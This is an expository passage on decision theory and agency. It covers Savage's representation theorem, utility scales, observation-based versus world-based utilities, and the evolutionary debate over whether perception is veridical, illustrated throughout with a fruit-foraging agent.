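The account so far starts with probabilities and utilities and derives the agent's choices from them. Savage instead started from an agent's preferences over acts and proved that, if they meet certain conditions, there are probabilities for events and utilities for consequences such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. On this reading, eating gets a higher number than leaving because the forager prefers to eat, so the +4 is not the reason for the preference.

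Savage's conditions are roughly these:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, what those shared consequences are doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
- If the agent prefers one consequence to another, it also prefers to get it in any event it doesn't dismiss as negligible.
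- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- The agent isn't indifferent between all consequences.
- If the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the worlds into events so small that changing either act's consequence in any one of them, however drastically, doesn't reverse the preference.

A further condition is needed only when there are infinitely many consequences.

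The sure-thing principle is closely related to choosing cell by cell. If two policies treat green fruit alike, the forager can compare them by looking only at red fruit. The cautious forager that can't decide between the original prior and its colour-swapped twin breaks this rule. These are the lower of the two expected utilities for each of its policies:

| | Leave green | Nibble green |
|---|---|---|
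| Leave red | 0 | −0.2 |
| Nibble red | −0.2 | +2 |

The agent prefers to do the same with red fruit as it does with green, whether that is leaving it or nibbling it. No single prior and set of utilities can represent these preferences as maximising expected utility.

If an agent meets the conditions, we can recover its probabilities and utilities by offering it bets. Suppose we have a spinner with a marked zone whose size we can adjust. We let the forager choose between getting a berry if a red fruit is ripe and getting the same berry if the spinner lands in the zone. If the forager is indifferent when the zone covers 80 percent of the circle, its probability for "ripe" is 0.8. We can then measure utilities by offering a gamble that gives a ripe meal if the spinner lands in the zone and illness otherwise. If the forager is indifferent between this gamble and nothing when the zone covers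 two thirds of the circle, then the utility of nothing lies two thirds of the way from illness to a ripe meal. This matches the original utilities of −20 for illness, 0 for nothing and +10 for a ripe meal.

### What the theorem assumes

The forager's four worlds don't meet Savage's last condition, because they can't be divided into smaller events. The least likely worlds each have a probability of 0.1, and a dreadful consequence in one of them could reverse the forager's preference between two actions. To apply the theorem, we would have to add something like the spinner's position to the description of each world, which would give infinitely many worlds.

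A more serious difficulty is that Savage's theory requires limited agents to have preferences over acts they can't carry out. With four worlds and three consequences (a ripe meal, illness or nothing), there are 3^4 = 81 acts, but only four are policies available to the forager that sees colour. The others include "fall ill if the fruit is ripe, and enjoy a ripe meal if it is toxic", which no forager could choose.

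Savage needs these strange acts to separate beliefs from utilities. Suppose one forager gives a red fruit a probability of 0.8 of being ripe and has the usual utilities. Another gives it a probability of only 0.5, but its utilities are 1.6 times as large if the fruit is ripe and 0.4 times as large if it is toxic, so it values eating a ripe fruit at +16 and a toxic one at −8. Both foragers value eating at +4 and nibbling at +4.4, and they make the same choices. We can't tell from what they do with red fruit whether a forager is confident that the fruit is ripe or just doesn't mind being ill very much. The strange acts would settle this by making the forager ill even when the fruit is ripe, as long as illness is equally bad in every world, which Savage also assumes.

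McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, make the same point about behaviour in general. We can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if we know its beliefs, and its beliefs only if we know how it values the results. They mention two other well-known theorems of this kind. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's uses preferences over lotteries, and Ethan Bolker's uses preferences over propositions.

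Savage's theorem doesn't prove that a rational agent has to meet his conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. An agent that can't rank its friendships against its career breaks Savage's first condition, but many people would hesitate to call it irrational. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. According to the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry, what matters is how the agent's attitudes cohere. A forager with coherent preferences has an expected utility for every act even if it knows nothing about probability.

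### Why foragers can't compare their figures

In Savage's theorem, an agent's preferences determine its probabilities uniquely, but they don't determine its utilities completely. If u represents the preferences, so does

u′ = k × u + m

for any positive number k and any number m. Multiplying by k changes the unit and adding m moves the zero, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

If we add 20 to each of the forager's utilities and divide the results by 30, a toxic meal is worth 0, nothing is worth 2/3 and a ripe meal is worth 1. The expected utility of eating a red fruit now changes from +4 to 0.8, and that of leaving it changes from 0 to about 0.67. The forager should still eat. Even the sign of the original figure depended on our giving "nothing" a utility of zero.

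Changing the scale doesn't change ratios of differences. On the original scale, eating is better than leaving by 4 and a ripe meal is better than a toxic one by 30, a ratio of 2/15. On the new scale, the differences are 2/15 and 1, so the ratio is the same. Irreducible regret is a difference, so it depends on the scale's unit but not on its zero. The colour-seeing forager's regret of 3 becomes 0.1 on the new scale.

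Suppose a second forager has an expected utility of +8 for eating a red fruit. We can't conclude that it would enjoy the fruit twice as much as the first forager, or that we should give it the fruit. The two may have the same preferences, with every utility doubled for the second. Adding their expected utilities is also arbitrary, because we could give either forager more weight in the total by changing its unit of utility.

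To compare the two foragers' expected utilities, we need a shared unit that their preferences don't provide, such as number of offspring or a designer's score applied to both. We could also set each forager's worst consequence to 0 and its best to 1, but this assumes that the best and worst are equally far apart for both, so a forager that is nearly indifferent to everything would count as much as one that cares intensely. We can compare the values of different senses for a single forager because its utilities stay the same.

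### Utility over percepts and over worlds

The forager's utility depends on the world, so eating a red-ripe fruit and eating a red-toxic one get different numbers. We could replace both with their average given the percept:

| World | Original utility of eating | Averaged utility of eating |
|---|---|---|
| red-ripe | +10 | +4 |
| red-toxic | −20 | +4 |
| green-ripe | +10 | −14 |
| green-toxic | −20 | −14 |

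The averaged utility depends only on the percept and the action. Averaging doesn't change the expected utility of any policy based on colour, so "eat if red" still yields +2 and "always eat" still yields −5. But an agent that could choose separately in every world would now get only 2 instead of 5, so the irreducible regret falls from 3 to 0. Being able to smell toxicity would gain a forager 3 per fruit under the original utilities but nothing under the averaged ones.

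In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger classify agents by whether their utility depends on the state of the environment, their observations, their actions, their internal states or some combination of these. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the world has an environment-based utility. One that values seeing a high score in a video game has an observation-based utility. Their "twitch bot", which just wants to twitch, has an action-based utility, and so do some people who follow moral rules about what to do. Someone who tries to bring about the best results but refuses to break certain rules has a utility that depends on both the environment and their actions.

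Suppose a pill stops the forager from feeling ill but doesn't stop the poison from harming it. A forager that values only its observations would be just as happy with the pill and a toxic fruit as with a ripe fruit that tastes the same, while one that values its health would prefer the ripe fruit. Without the pill, an observation-based forager can still avoid toxic fruit because it would feel ill an hour later. A percept-based utility therefore ignores only the hidden differences that never affect what the agent perceives.

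Xu and Hubinger think that behaviour usually can't reveal which type of utility an agent has. In their example, Alice cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. We could also describe her as caring only about her observations if we add that she intensely dislikes the observation of entering the simulation. That description explains the same behaviour but is more complicated. They suggest preferring the simpler description, though this gives an approximate answer at best. For a thermostat, descriptions based on observations and on internal states are about equally simple.

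In a few very small environments, behaviour can rule out a type. Suppose the environment is a single switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone. An agent that cared only about the switch's position would stop flipping once the switch was in the position it preferred. If the agent always flips the switch, its utility can't depend only on the environment, unless the agent is indifferent between the two positions.

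### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies agents that care about things they don't directly perceive. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone from malaria in Africa, but may never see the result. We can replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what Alice has perceived and done. As with the forager's averaged utilities, this preserves the expected utility of every policy but not its regret.

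In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent has two buttons and always receives the same percept. Its first reward is 1/2. After that, pressing one button leads to a hidden reward of 1 and pressing the other leads to 0, but the agent never learns which is which. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, it expects 1/2 at every step whatever it does. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, its expected total is 5. An agent that knew which button was which would get 1/2 at first and 1 at every later step, for a total of 9.5. The regret is therefore 4.5, and experience can't reduce it. If we replace the hidden reward with its expected value of 1/2, even the informed agent gets 5, and the regret disappears.

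Kosoy blames this on giving different rewards to states that no experiment could tell apart. She instead defines states by the percepts that would follow each possible course of action, much as Ay and Löhr define an agent's Umwelt, and lets the reward depend only on these states. She also requires the reward of a random mixture of states to be the average of their rewards. She proves that the agent could always estimate such a reward with an experiment whose result is correct on average. The experiment may have serious drawbacks. In one of her examples, an agent shapes metal inside a closed box and can check for paperclips only by opening a shutter, which ruins them.

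Even an agent that perceives the whole state may not perceive its reward. Kosoy describes a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it does an experiment.

Kosoy's condition makes rewards easier to learn about, but an agent can coherently care about something it could never check. She notes that her definition doesn't seem to cover an agent that destroys itself to achieve something, such as a bodyguard robot that dies to protect someone. Once destroyed, the robot can't observe whether the person survived.

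### Small worlds

The labels "ripe" and "toxic" leave out much about a fruit. Savage distinguished between a *small world*, a simplified problem that an agent can manage, and a larger world that describes the situation in more detail. Garrabrant and colleagues ask what guarantees that the best act in the small world is also the best in the larger one.

Suppose three in ten ripe fruits hide a wasp, and eating one of these is worth −10. The forager has never thought about wasps and gives every ripe fruit a utility of +10. The correct average for ripe fruit is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = +4. Eating a red fruit is therefore worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−20) = −0.8 on average, so the forager is wrong to eat it.

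There is a guarantee if each coarse utility is the correct average of the finer ones. Suppose the coarse world w contains several finer worlds v. If

u(w, a) = the sum, over all finer worlds v in w, of P(v | w) × u(v, a),

then every act has the same expected utility in both descriptions, because averaging within each coarse world and then across them gives the same result as averaging over all the finer worlds at once. The ranking of the acts therefore stays the same. But the forager needs to know about wasps to calculate these averages, and the point of the small world was to avoid such details. The finer description may also leave out something important, so the same question arises again.

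Even if the averages are correct, the coarse act is guaranteed to be the best only among those already considered. Suppose the forager can shake a fruit and hear whether there is a wasp inside. Eating a red fruit only if it is silent has an expected utility of 0.56 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = +1.6, assuming that toxic fruits never contain wasps. This is better than either leaving the fruit or eating it without shaking, but a forager that has never thought of wasps has no reason to consider it.

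Garrabrant and colleagues use Cartesian frames to move between detailed and coarse descriptions. A function assigns each detailed outcome to a coarse one, which might ignore the colour of Amy's socks and record only that she had a sandwich for lunch. Applying this function to every entry in a decision matrix gives the coarse matrix. Two acts that differed only in the ignored details now have identical rows, which can be merged. This shows which differences the coarse description loses, but not whether they matter.

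A small world and a perceptual cell both group worlds together, but only a small world leaves the differences between the grouped worlds out of the agent's calculation. A forager that can't see toxicity can still give each possibility a probability and a utility, but it can't account for wasps if it has never thought of them.

### Behaviour that looks optimal

Savage assumed that we know an agent's preferences, including preferences over acts it can't perform. McGregor and colleagues start with behaviour alone. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but not how it works inside or what it is for. The theorist looks for an environment and a goal that would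 make this behaviour optimal.

In this model, the environment sends the system percepts and may also produce a "success" that the system doesn't perceive. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. The environment represents what the theorist takes the system to "believe" about its surroundings and the goal the system seems to pursue, so it may differ from the real environment.

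Every policy is optimal for some environment of this kind. For example, if success is impossible, all policies are equally good. McGregor and colleagues prove that, when any policy is available, a policy can be the *only* optimal one for some environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it uses no lottery.

The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses an environment built to reward exactly that policy. For example, "eat if green" is the forager's worst policy at −7. In the environment built for it, red and green fruits appear at random, and the forager succeeds with probability 3/4 at each step as long as it has eaten every green fruit and left every red one. Once it departs from the policy, success becomes impossible. A forager that always follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy does worse because it has some chance of departing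 before the first success.

The converse also holds. A policy that uses a lottery is a mixture of other policies, and at least one of those does just as well, so the policy with the lottery can't be the only best one. This is also why lotteries never helped the forager with a single fruit.

We can't identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. For example, a stone that never moves is the unique best performer in an environment that punishes movement. Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion about rewards that may depend on the agent's whole history, because every policy is optimal for some reward function of this kind. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it is often useful to explain a system by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does, but their model has no way to rank explanations. The environments that fit a given policy can be completely different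 from each other, unlike Savage's utilities, which are fixed apart from their unit and zero.

The probabilities in these explanations may not be forecasts either. Suppose an agent has already succeeded with probability 0.9 but can't perceive whether it has. Action B would bring a first success if the agent hasn't yet succeeded, while action A would bring only a second success, which is worth nothing, if it has. The best choice is B, so the agent behaves as if it were certain that it hadn't yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy remains optimal after each step if the theorist updates the environment on the latest percept and action and on the assumption that no success has occurred.

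### Why the result fails for bounded agents

McGregor and colleagues represent an agent's limits by restricting which policies it can use. Part of their result still holds under this restriction, because removing other policies can't make a deterministic policy worse. Any deterministic policy that remains available is still the unique best policy in the environment built for it. But a randomized policy can now be uniquely best too.

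An example is a version of the absent-minded driver problem in which the driver succeeds only by leaving at the second of many identical exits. The best policy is to continue with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. This policy is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic policies, including "continue once, then exit", which always succeeds. But that policy requires memory, and the only deterministic policies available to the driver, "always continue" and "always exit", never succeed. The argument against lotteries, that some deterministic policy in the mixture does at least as well, fails here because the driver can't follow the better policies.

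Limited memory also makes it harder to attribute beliefs to the driver over time. After the driver has passed one exit, the updated environment rewards leaving at the next, so a driver that left with probability close to 1 would do better than one that tosses a fair coin. This driver still tosses the coin, so the theorist can't explain its behaviour by saying that it has updated its beliefs and now knows where it is. The updating works if, for any two policies the agent can follow, it can also follow one up to some point in its history and then switch to the other. An agent without memory can't do this, because it can't tell when it has reached that point.

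McGregor and colleagues suspect that studying bounded agents could help explain why some attributions of beliefs and goals seem more natural than others. Their theory concerns only whether behaviour is consistent with a belief, not how the agent thinks. For example, someone can believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without ever having considered that the square of that number is 49.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead start with a model of a system's internal states and a particular decision problem. They check whether the states can represent beliefs about the hidden parts of that problem, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and its goal. Two machines with exactly the same behaviour could in principle get different results, because one may keep track of something that the other doesn't.

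## What an agent must represent to act well

The forager needs only a two-entry rule to eat red fruit and leave green fruit. It does not need to represent ripeness, or the probability of 0.8 that makes the rule good. Some researchers have concluded that evolution does not generally tend to produce animals that perceive the world as it is. Others have proved that an agent that does well at enough different tasks must carry information about its world, even if nobody designed it to. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the range of tasks.

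### Guessing the world or averaging over worlds

Many vision scientists believe that natural selection makes perception more accurate, because accurate perception is more useful. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, challenge this belief with a model in which an organism chooses between territories. It perceives each territory through a perception map, which may be noisy, and every world has a fitness value of zero or more, which plays the part of utility. The organism knows the prior, the map and the fitness function, and can use either of two strategies:

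- *Truth* finds the most probable world given each percept and looks up the fitness of that world. It then picks the percept whose guessed world has the highest fitness.
- *Fitness-only* averages the fitness of all the worlds, weighted by their probabilities given each percept. It then picks the percept with the highest average.

The Fitness-only strategy therefore maximises expected utility, while the Truth strategy acts as if the most probable world were certain. In the paper's example, an organism chooses between two percepts that three kinds of food can produce.

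| Food | Prior | Chance of percept 1 | Chance of percept 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Given percept 1, the most probable food is B, with probability 9/13. Given percept 2, it is C, with probability 3/5. An agent using the Truth strategy compares only the fitness of these two foods, 4 for B and 3 for C, and picks percept 1. But percept 1 has an expected fitness of 5, while percept 2 has an expected fitness of 6.6 because it comes with a one in five chance of food A. The agent chooses worse because it ignores A, which is never the most probable food.

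The forager can lose in the same way if eating a toxic fruit has a utility of −50 instead of −20. A red fruit is ripe with probability 0.8, so a forager that uses Truth assumes it is ripe and eats it, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2. A forager that uses Fitness-only leaves the fruit and gets 0. With the original utility of −20, both foragers eat red fruit and leave green fruit, so assuming the more likely state does no harm. A forager that uses Truth eats whenever a fruit is more likely ripe than toxic, regardless of the utilities. A forager that uses Fitness-only eats when the probability that the fruit is ripe is above 2/3 if the utility of eating a toxic fruit is −20, and above 5/6 if it is −50.

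Truth also depends on how finely we describe the world. Suppose we divide red-ripe into ten equally likely sizes and leave red-toxic whole. Given red, each size of ripe fruit now has a probability of 0.08, and red-toxic still has 0.2. Red-toxic is therefore the most probable single world, so a forager that uses Truth stops eating red fruit, although the fruit and the averages are unchanged.

### What the theorem covers

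Fitness-only picks the percept with the highest expected fitness, so Truth can't do better on average. This follows directly from the definitions. To turn it into a claim about evolution, Prakash and colleagues use a game in which two organisms take turns to pick territories. In a very large population, one strategy drives out another if it scores at least as well against both kinds of opponent and strictly better against one of them. Fitness-only meets this condition whenever the two strategies have different favourite percepts, apart from ties. The authors then estimate how often the favourites differ, and arrive at the *Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem*:

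over all possible fitness functions and priors, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of percepts. The bound is 1/3 for four percepts, 3/5 for six and about 0.98 for a hundred. For two percepts it is −1, so it tells us nothing about the forager or about the authors' own example.

The probability in the theorem is over fitness functions and priors, as if someone picked both at random. It isn't the probability that a particular animal would lose by guessing, since real fitness functions don't come from a random draw. The bound also counts a tiny advantage the same as a large one.

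The manuscript's derivation of the bound is flawed. It divides n, the number of ways the strategies can agree on a favourite, by n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs of *different* percepts. The result, 2/(n − 1), is meant to be the probability that they agree, but for two percepts it equals 2. If the favourites were independent and equally likely to be any percept, they would agree with probability 1/n, and the stated bound would hold comfortably. But they aren't independent, because the world that Truth guesses also counts towards the average. If each percept comes from only one world, the guess is always right and the strategies never differ, however many percepts there are. A sound version would have to specify how many worlds share a percept and how likely each fitness function is. The flaw doesn't affect the basic point that Truth can't beat Fitness-only on average.

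### The interface theory of perception

Prakash and colleagues take the theorem as support for the *interface theory of perception*, which one of them, Donald Hoffman, has defended since 2009. On this theory, perception resembles a computer desktop. A folder on the screen is useful because it hides where the files are on the disk. According to the theory, the senses likewise hide objective reality and guide behaviour that keeps the animal alive. Prakash and colleagues think that even the three-dimensional space and solid objects we see may belong to the interface and not to the world.

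The theorem doesn't establish this, because it compares two ways of using a percept and gives both strategies the same perception map. A forager using Truth and one using Fitness-only see the same colours and have the same cells. The paper calls the strategies perceptual because each one relabels the percepts in its own order of preference, but relabelling percepts doesn't change which worlds an agent can tell apart.

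Fitness-only also relies on the probabilities of worlds. It applies Bayes' rule, as Truth does, but calculates its averages over the whole resulting distribution, while Truth keeps only the most probable world. Fitness-only, the winning strategy, therefore uses more information about the world than Truth does.

A defender of the interface theory could answer that an animal need not calculate anything, because natural selection could give it a table of averages, such as "red is worth +4", without any probabilities. This works as long as the fitness function stays the same. But Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem also covers fitness functions that change over time, since both strategies face the same function at any moment. If the harm from toxic fruit rises from 20 to 50, a forager that knows the probability is 0.8 can calculate the new average at once, while a forager with only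 the table has no way to work it out.

The authors reply that they had both strategies infer states of the world only so that the two could compete on equal terms. They think perception relies on inferences among the animal's representations, which need not resemble the world at all. Their view may be right, but a contest between two strategies that both infer states of the world is weak evidence for it.

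Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, give a more direct argument, which does compare perception maps. They imagine an animal that sees its food in only two shades. If more food is always better, seeing light where there is a lot of food and dark where there is little works well. But if a medium amount is best, as with oxygen or blood glucose, the animal does better if it sees light where there is a medium amount and dark where there is too little or too much, because it can then feed wherever it sees light.

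They call perception *veridical* if it preserves some structure in the world, such as the order from less to more. They count the possible payoff functions and prove that the share that preserve this order approaches zero as the numbers of states and payoff values grow. With ten amounts of food and ten payoff values, for example, only 92,378 of the ten billion functions never fall as the amount rises. They prove similar results for three other structures, which matter for perceiving rearrangements, rotations and probabilities.

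Counting every function equally is a strong assumption, because in most of the ten billion the payoff jumps erratically from one amount of food to the next. If neighbouring amounts had unrelated payoffs, an animal would gain nothing by perceiving the amount. Counting only smooth functions would make more sense, although a smooth function can still peak in the middle.

In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva recalls a 2015 objection by Anderson that applies even to a payoff with a peak. An animal often has to correct its own condition, and to do so it must know whether it has too much or too little of something. A thermostat that detected only "wrong temperature" couldn't determine whether to turn the heating on or off. The animal in the food example doesn't have this problem because it can only choose where to feed.

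### Many goals and one perception map

Animals also have more than one goal. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. To choose a pool for its eggs, the frog doesn't need to distinguish fresh water from very salty water, since both are bad for them. But the best fly larvae live in fresh water, so a frog that couldn't tell the two apart would hunt badly.

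The frog could avoid the problem if its perception changed with its goal, so that pools looked one way when it was laying eggs and another way when it was hungry. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even after you have measured them. What a person knows or wants seems to have little effect on what they see. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this claim is controversial, and make their argument conditional on it.

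They tested the idea by simulating evolution. The world contains eleven amounts of a resource, and an agent sees each amount as either red or green. This perception map stays fixed throughout the agent's life. In each of 100 rounds, the agent learns which payoff function applies, works out which colour has the higher expected payoff, and takes a resource of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit the map with occasional random changes. Each run had 1,000 agents and lasted 1,500 generations, and there were 1,000 runs for each number of payoff functions.

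They count a map as veridical if it keeps the amounts in order. For example, a map that shows amounts 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green is veridical, but one that shows 1 to 3 and 9 to 11 as red and the rest as green is not.

| Number of payoff functions | Runs in which the most common map ended up veridical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, the simulation roughly reproduces the earlier results in favour of the interface theory. Reversing those results took hundreds of functions because the researchers chose the functions at random, and many were similar. In a second set of simulations, two very different functions were enough. When the two functions overlapped by about 10 percent, a veridical map won every run, and at about 50 percent it won 91 percent of runs. When the functions were nearly identical, interface maps won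 90 percent of runs.

The set-up disadvantaged veridical maps in some ways. Only about 1 percent of the 2,048 possible maps are veridical, so most starting agents had non-veridical maps and most mutations produced them. The researchers also left out payoff functions that always rise or always fall, which would have rewarded veridical maps automatically. But payoffs changed gradually, so neighbouring amounts tended to have similar payoffs under every function. This made a colour that covered a single stretch of amounts a good guide to payoffs in general.

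An interface theorist could still average all the payoff functions into one and say that perception adapts to the average. Berke and colleagues reply that an animal's fitness depends on what a thing is worth at the moment of acting. If a predator appears, it doesn't help to perceive an apple's average value for eating and throwing.

Berke and colleagues conclude that people's many goals lead them to see the world as it is, but their simulations support a weaker conclusion. The most successful map divided eleven amounts into two groups, which preserved their order but lost nearly everything else. Veridical maps might also lose their advantage in a richer world. Berke and colleagues note that an animal able to perceive more dimensions than it had tasks could use each dimension for just one task. They also accept that the interface theory may suit an animal with few goals, such as a dung beetle.

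### Which distinctions a set of tasks requires

Dalla Riva's preprint replaces the simulations with a theorem. An agent has one fixed perception map and faces tasks that occur with known probabilities. A task f gives each world w a number f(w), such as the benefit of eating the fruit, and the agent estimates that number from its percept. Its best estimate is the average of f over the cell, and its error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value.

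The cost of merging two worlds depends on how differently the tasks value them:

d(v, w) = the average, over all tasks f, of (f(v) − f(w))².

If d(v, w) is zero, the tasks never distinguish v from w, except for tasks with a total probability of zero, so the agent can merge these worlds without error. If d(v, w) is positive, merging them causes some error. The agent can therefore avoid all error exactly when it assigns different percepts to any two worlds that the tasks distinguish. Dalla Riva calls a map from worlds to percepts that does this *ecologically veridical*.

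If the forager's only task is to estimate the value of eating a fruit, it needs to separate ripe from toxic but not red from green, so two percepts are enough. If it must also judge, equally often, whether a fruit will make red dye, with a red fruit worth 1 and a green fruit worth 0, it has to distinguish all four worlds and needs four percepts to avoid error.

If the forager has only two percepts, it cannot do both tasks perfectly. A forager that smells toxicity estimates the value of eating perfectly, and its average squared error across the two tasks is 0.08, all of it from the dye task. A forager that sees colour judges the dye perfectly, but its error is 72, because a ripe fruit is worth +10 and a toxic one −20. Smelling toxicity is therefore better here. The best map depends on how often each task comes up and how much is at stake.

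Adding a new kind of task never reduces the number of distinctions an error-free map needs. No fixed number of tasks guarantees full veridicality, but a single task requires the agent to distinguish every world if it gives each one a different value. Dalla Riva also proves, in a simplified model of evolution, that a population converges on the best map that mutations can reach.

This theorem refutes the interface theory less fully than it may seem to, because it uses "veridical" in a different sense. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* asks whether perception preserves structures such as order, while Dalla Riva asks only whether it distinguishes between worlds. A map that gave every amount of food its own colour, in a completely scrambled order, would be fully veridical in Dalla Riva's sense and not at all in the other.

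The theorem also requires more than acting well, since it penalises estimation errors that may not affect any choice. If one fruit is worth +10 and another +9, and the forager can only eat or leave each one, it should eat both, so it loses nothing by confusing them.

### Why a good predictor needs memory

An agent that acts over time can do as well as possible by keeping a belief state, but this doesn't prove that a successful agent must keep anything like one. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) looks for conditions under which it must.

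Nayebi tests an agent with bets. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, for example "bite the fruit and taste something sweet". The agent first bets for or against the result. The actions then follow automatically, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. Let p be the probability of the result given everything the agent has perceived and done, and let m be the distance between p and 1/2. An agent that always makes the better bet succeeds with probability 1/2 + m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability x, the proportion of this success that it loses is

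regret = x × 4m / (1 + 2m).

So a low regret means that the agent rarely bets the wrong way, except on tests that are close to a coin toss.

Suppose the forager sees a fruit's colour in the morning and must bet that evening, in the dark, on whether it is ripe. A red fruit is ripe with probability 0.8 and a green one with probability 0.2, but the forager's evening percept is darkness in both cases. If it has forgotten the colour, it must bet on "ripe" with the same probability for both, so any change that helps after red hurts equally after green. If red and green are equally common, it wins half of its bets, whereas a forager that remembers the colour can win 80 percent. The forgetful forager's regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375.

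The general theorem follows the same reasoning. Take pairs of histories that end in the same percept. Suppose that an agent's memory is in the same state after both, and that a test has a probability of at least 1/2 + g after one and at most 1/2 − g after the other. The agent's bets are the same in both cases, so its chances of betting wrongly add up to 1. If such pairs and tests make up a share s of the evaluation, the agent's average regret is at least

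s × ½ × 4g / (1 + 2g).

For the forager's evening bets, g is 0.3 and the bound is 0.375 × s. If one bet in ten is of this kind, a forager that forgets colours has an average regret of at least 0.0375. If an agent has a lower average regret, its memory must differ after at least some of these pairs.

The theorem holds even for agents that randomise, and they need not be optimal or even do well on every test. But it applies only to distinctions that the tests cover, and Nayebi points out that any theorem of this kind has the same limit. If nobody asks about ripeness in the evening, the forager can forget the colour without incurring regret.

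Bets at even odds also show only which side of 1/2 a probability is on. The forager bets on "ripe" after seeing red whether the probability is 0.8 or 0.9. To recover the number, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of success. For example, there could be ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the probability is 0.8, a perfect forager prefers betting on a red fruit to the eight lotteries up to 0.75 and prefers the other two lotteries to the bet, so the estimate is 8/10. Savage's theory uses a spinner to measure beliefs in a similar way, but Nayebi also bounds the estimate's error when the agent is imperfect. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error is at most 2r + 1/(4K²).

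Nayebi draws further conclusions for particular sets of tests. Suppose the forager moves between its usual forest and one in which red fruit is mostly toxic. The same percept then requires opposite bets in the two forests, so a forager with low regret must keep track of which forest it is in. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, which also affect many choices at once. The theorem shows only that the agent must have this information, and Nayebi makes no claim about what, if anything, the agent feels.

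One could object that these theorems assume much of what they prove, since they test agents on predictions and conclude that agents that predict well must keep the information that prediction requires. Their contribution is to show how much regret an agent incurs by forgetting that information, and that randomising can't avoid this regret. The theorems don't show whether an agent that hunts, drives or writes programs faces enough such tests, which depends on the agent's work.

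### Recovering the world from an agent's choices

If an agent is good at enough goals, someone who knows nothing about its world can work out how that world behaves by asking the agent what it would do. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved a version of this in 2025 for agents that see everything and never randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

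The world has finitely many states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. Given any goal up to a certain complexity, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, where δ is less than 1/2. The aim is to recover p, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

Suppose that shaking a certain branch brings down a fruit with probability 0.3, and that the fruit always grows back. We give the forager an either-or goal:

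- raise the left hand now, and then get a fruit from at most k of the next 20 shakes, or
- raise the right hand now, and then get a fruit from more than k of them.

The forager commits to one half of the goal by raising a hand. The probability of at most 5 fruits is 0.42, and the probability of at most 6 is 0.61. A perfect forager therefore raises its right hand when k is 5 or less and its left hand when k is 6 or more. We can infer from this switch, without watching any shakes, that about 5 or 6 in 20 succeed.

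In general, we use n attempts and divide the last k for which the agent favours "more than k" by n. The error of this estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

For the branch and a perfect forager, this is about 0.19 with 20 shakes and 0.02 with 1,000. As δ approaches 1/2, L grows without limit. An agent allowed to do half as well as the best policy could choose a hand by tossing a coin every time, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

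Cifuentes proves that much simpler goals are enough for agents that see everything and don't randomise. For example, we could ask the agent to choose between one failure and a run of r successes. If the probability of success, p, is 0.8, a failure has probability 0.2, seven successes in a row have probability 0.21, and eight have probability 0.17. A perfect agent therefore chooses the run of seven but not the run of eight, and we can infer from these two choices that p is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

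### Why this works even when every state looks the same

Cifuentes proves that the bound for the either-or goals holds however little the agent perceives. Even a forager that receives the same percept in every state can carry out either half of the goal as well as one with perfect sight, by wandering and trying its actions at random. Since the world is finite and the forager can reach every state from every other, with probability 1 it will eventually shake the branch twenty times. Each shake brings down a fruit with probability 0.3, whether or not the forager notices. The forager needs knowledge only to decide which hand to raise at the start, and to get that right for every k it must have information about p.

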